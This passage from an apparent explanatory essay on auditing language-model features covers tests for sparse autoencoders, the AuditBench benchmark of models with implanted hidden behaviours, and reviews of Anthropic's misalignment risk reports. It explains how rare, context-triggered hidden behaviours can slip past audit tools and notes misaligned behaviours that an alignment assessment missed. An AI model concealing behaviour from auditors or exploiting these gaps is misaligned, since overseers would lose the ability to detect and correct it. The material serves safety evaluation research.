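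If the true detection rate were 95 per cent, the chance of finding all 59 circles would be 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5 per cent. A perfect result therefore supports a rate of at least 95 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. One miss in 60 reduces the supported rate to about 92 per cent, and a claim of 99 per cent requires finding all of 299 circles. These calculations assume the circles are independent. If they all share one dictionary, a single training failure could affect many at once, so the organisers should repeat the test with several training runs.

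A control is also necessary, because some popular scores hardly depend on learning the right directions. Shi and colleagues discuss work by Korznikov and colleagues in which SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting positions scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. An audit procedure should find the planted circles with a trained dictionary and fail to find them with a near-random one. If it succeeds with both, the auditors may be finding the circles without relying on the learned directions.

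Circles planted in random planes may be easier to find than real features. Training can place related features close together or merge features that occur together, so the organisers should also plant some circles near existing atoms and some that always occur with a common feature. More seriously, later layers do not use a circle added to stored activations, so steering and patching cannot confirm it.

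Training a model on a task that requires the feature would address this. Learning addition on a clock face, for instance, produces circles that the network uses. But the organisers no longer control the exact geometry and may not know the right answer. The two kinds of test are complementary because added circles test whether the method can recover a known shape, while trained circles test whether it can find something the network uses.

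Any certificate would apply only to the model and dictionary tested. Bal recommends repeating the causal tests whenever someone retrains the SAE. In that study, retraining the same design changed the exact counts. Fine-tuning the language model could also add features or move existing ones.

Certifying a model's features would not guarantee that the model behaves safely. A model could use ordinary features for accounting, persuasion and planning to help someone commit fraud, without having a separate feature for fraud. Auditors with a complete list of features would still have to find out which combinations the model uses and for what purpose.

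### Coverage in published audits

*AuditBench* (2026) evaluates auditing methods on language models with deliberately implanted hidden behaviours. The auditor is an AI agent with several tools, one of which reports SAE features for Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open model from Meta. The tool's settings show how selective such an examination can be:

- It runs the target model on 50 fixed prompts and reads the activations at layer 50.
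- At each token, it keeps the 50 features with the largest activations.
- It uses another language model to remove features that seem low-level or syntactic.
- It then removes token positions whose active features do not form a coherent group.

If a hidden behaviour activates a feature on one prompt in 100, the chance that 50 random prompts all miss it is about 61 per cent. At one prompt in 1,000, it is 95 per cent. The filters could also remove relevant evidence. An atom for a range of dates may seem low-level even if the hidden behaviour depends on the date, and a suspicious feature may lower a position's coherence score because it does not fit the context. The dictionary was built for the original Llama model, so it would have no dedicated atom for a direction created when researchers implanted the behaviour.

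These choices are reasonable for an agent that needs clues. Even an incomplete search can find real faults, because one revealing feature can lead the agent to the hidden behaviour, which it can then confirm with the other tools. Filtering leaves the agent less irrelevant material to examine. But if the tool returns nothing suspicious, that is weak evidence that the model has no hidden behaviour.

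Developers' safety arguments also depend on coverage, even when they rely mainly on behaviour rather than features. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe, pervasive and unknown misalignment is very unlikely in the company's models. Misalignment here means acting against the developers' intentions. The argument draws on experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce misalignment, an analysis of the models' actual training and an alignment assessment.

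The report separately considers misalignment that appears only in particular contexts. It concludes that the expected harm from severe cases is low, but lists as a limitation that some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than expected. The difference between general and context-specific misalignment resembles the difference between common and rare features. A general assessment has many chances to detect a tendency that affects most inputs, but may never include the context that triggers a rare one.

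In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6. METR noted misaligned behaviours that the company's alignment assessment had missed, and suspected that others remained undetected.

METR's review of the August report was relatively lightweight and used only Anthropic's internal version. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. However, they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

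Jurkovic and colleagues agreed mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. That reason does not depend on a complete search for misalignment, but it weakens as models become more capable.
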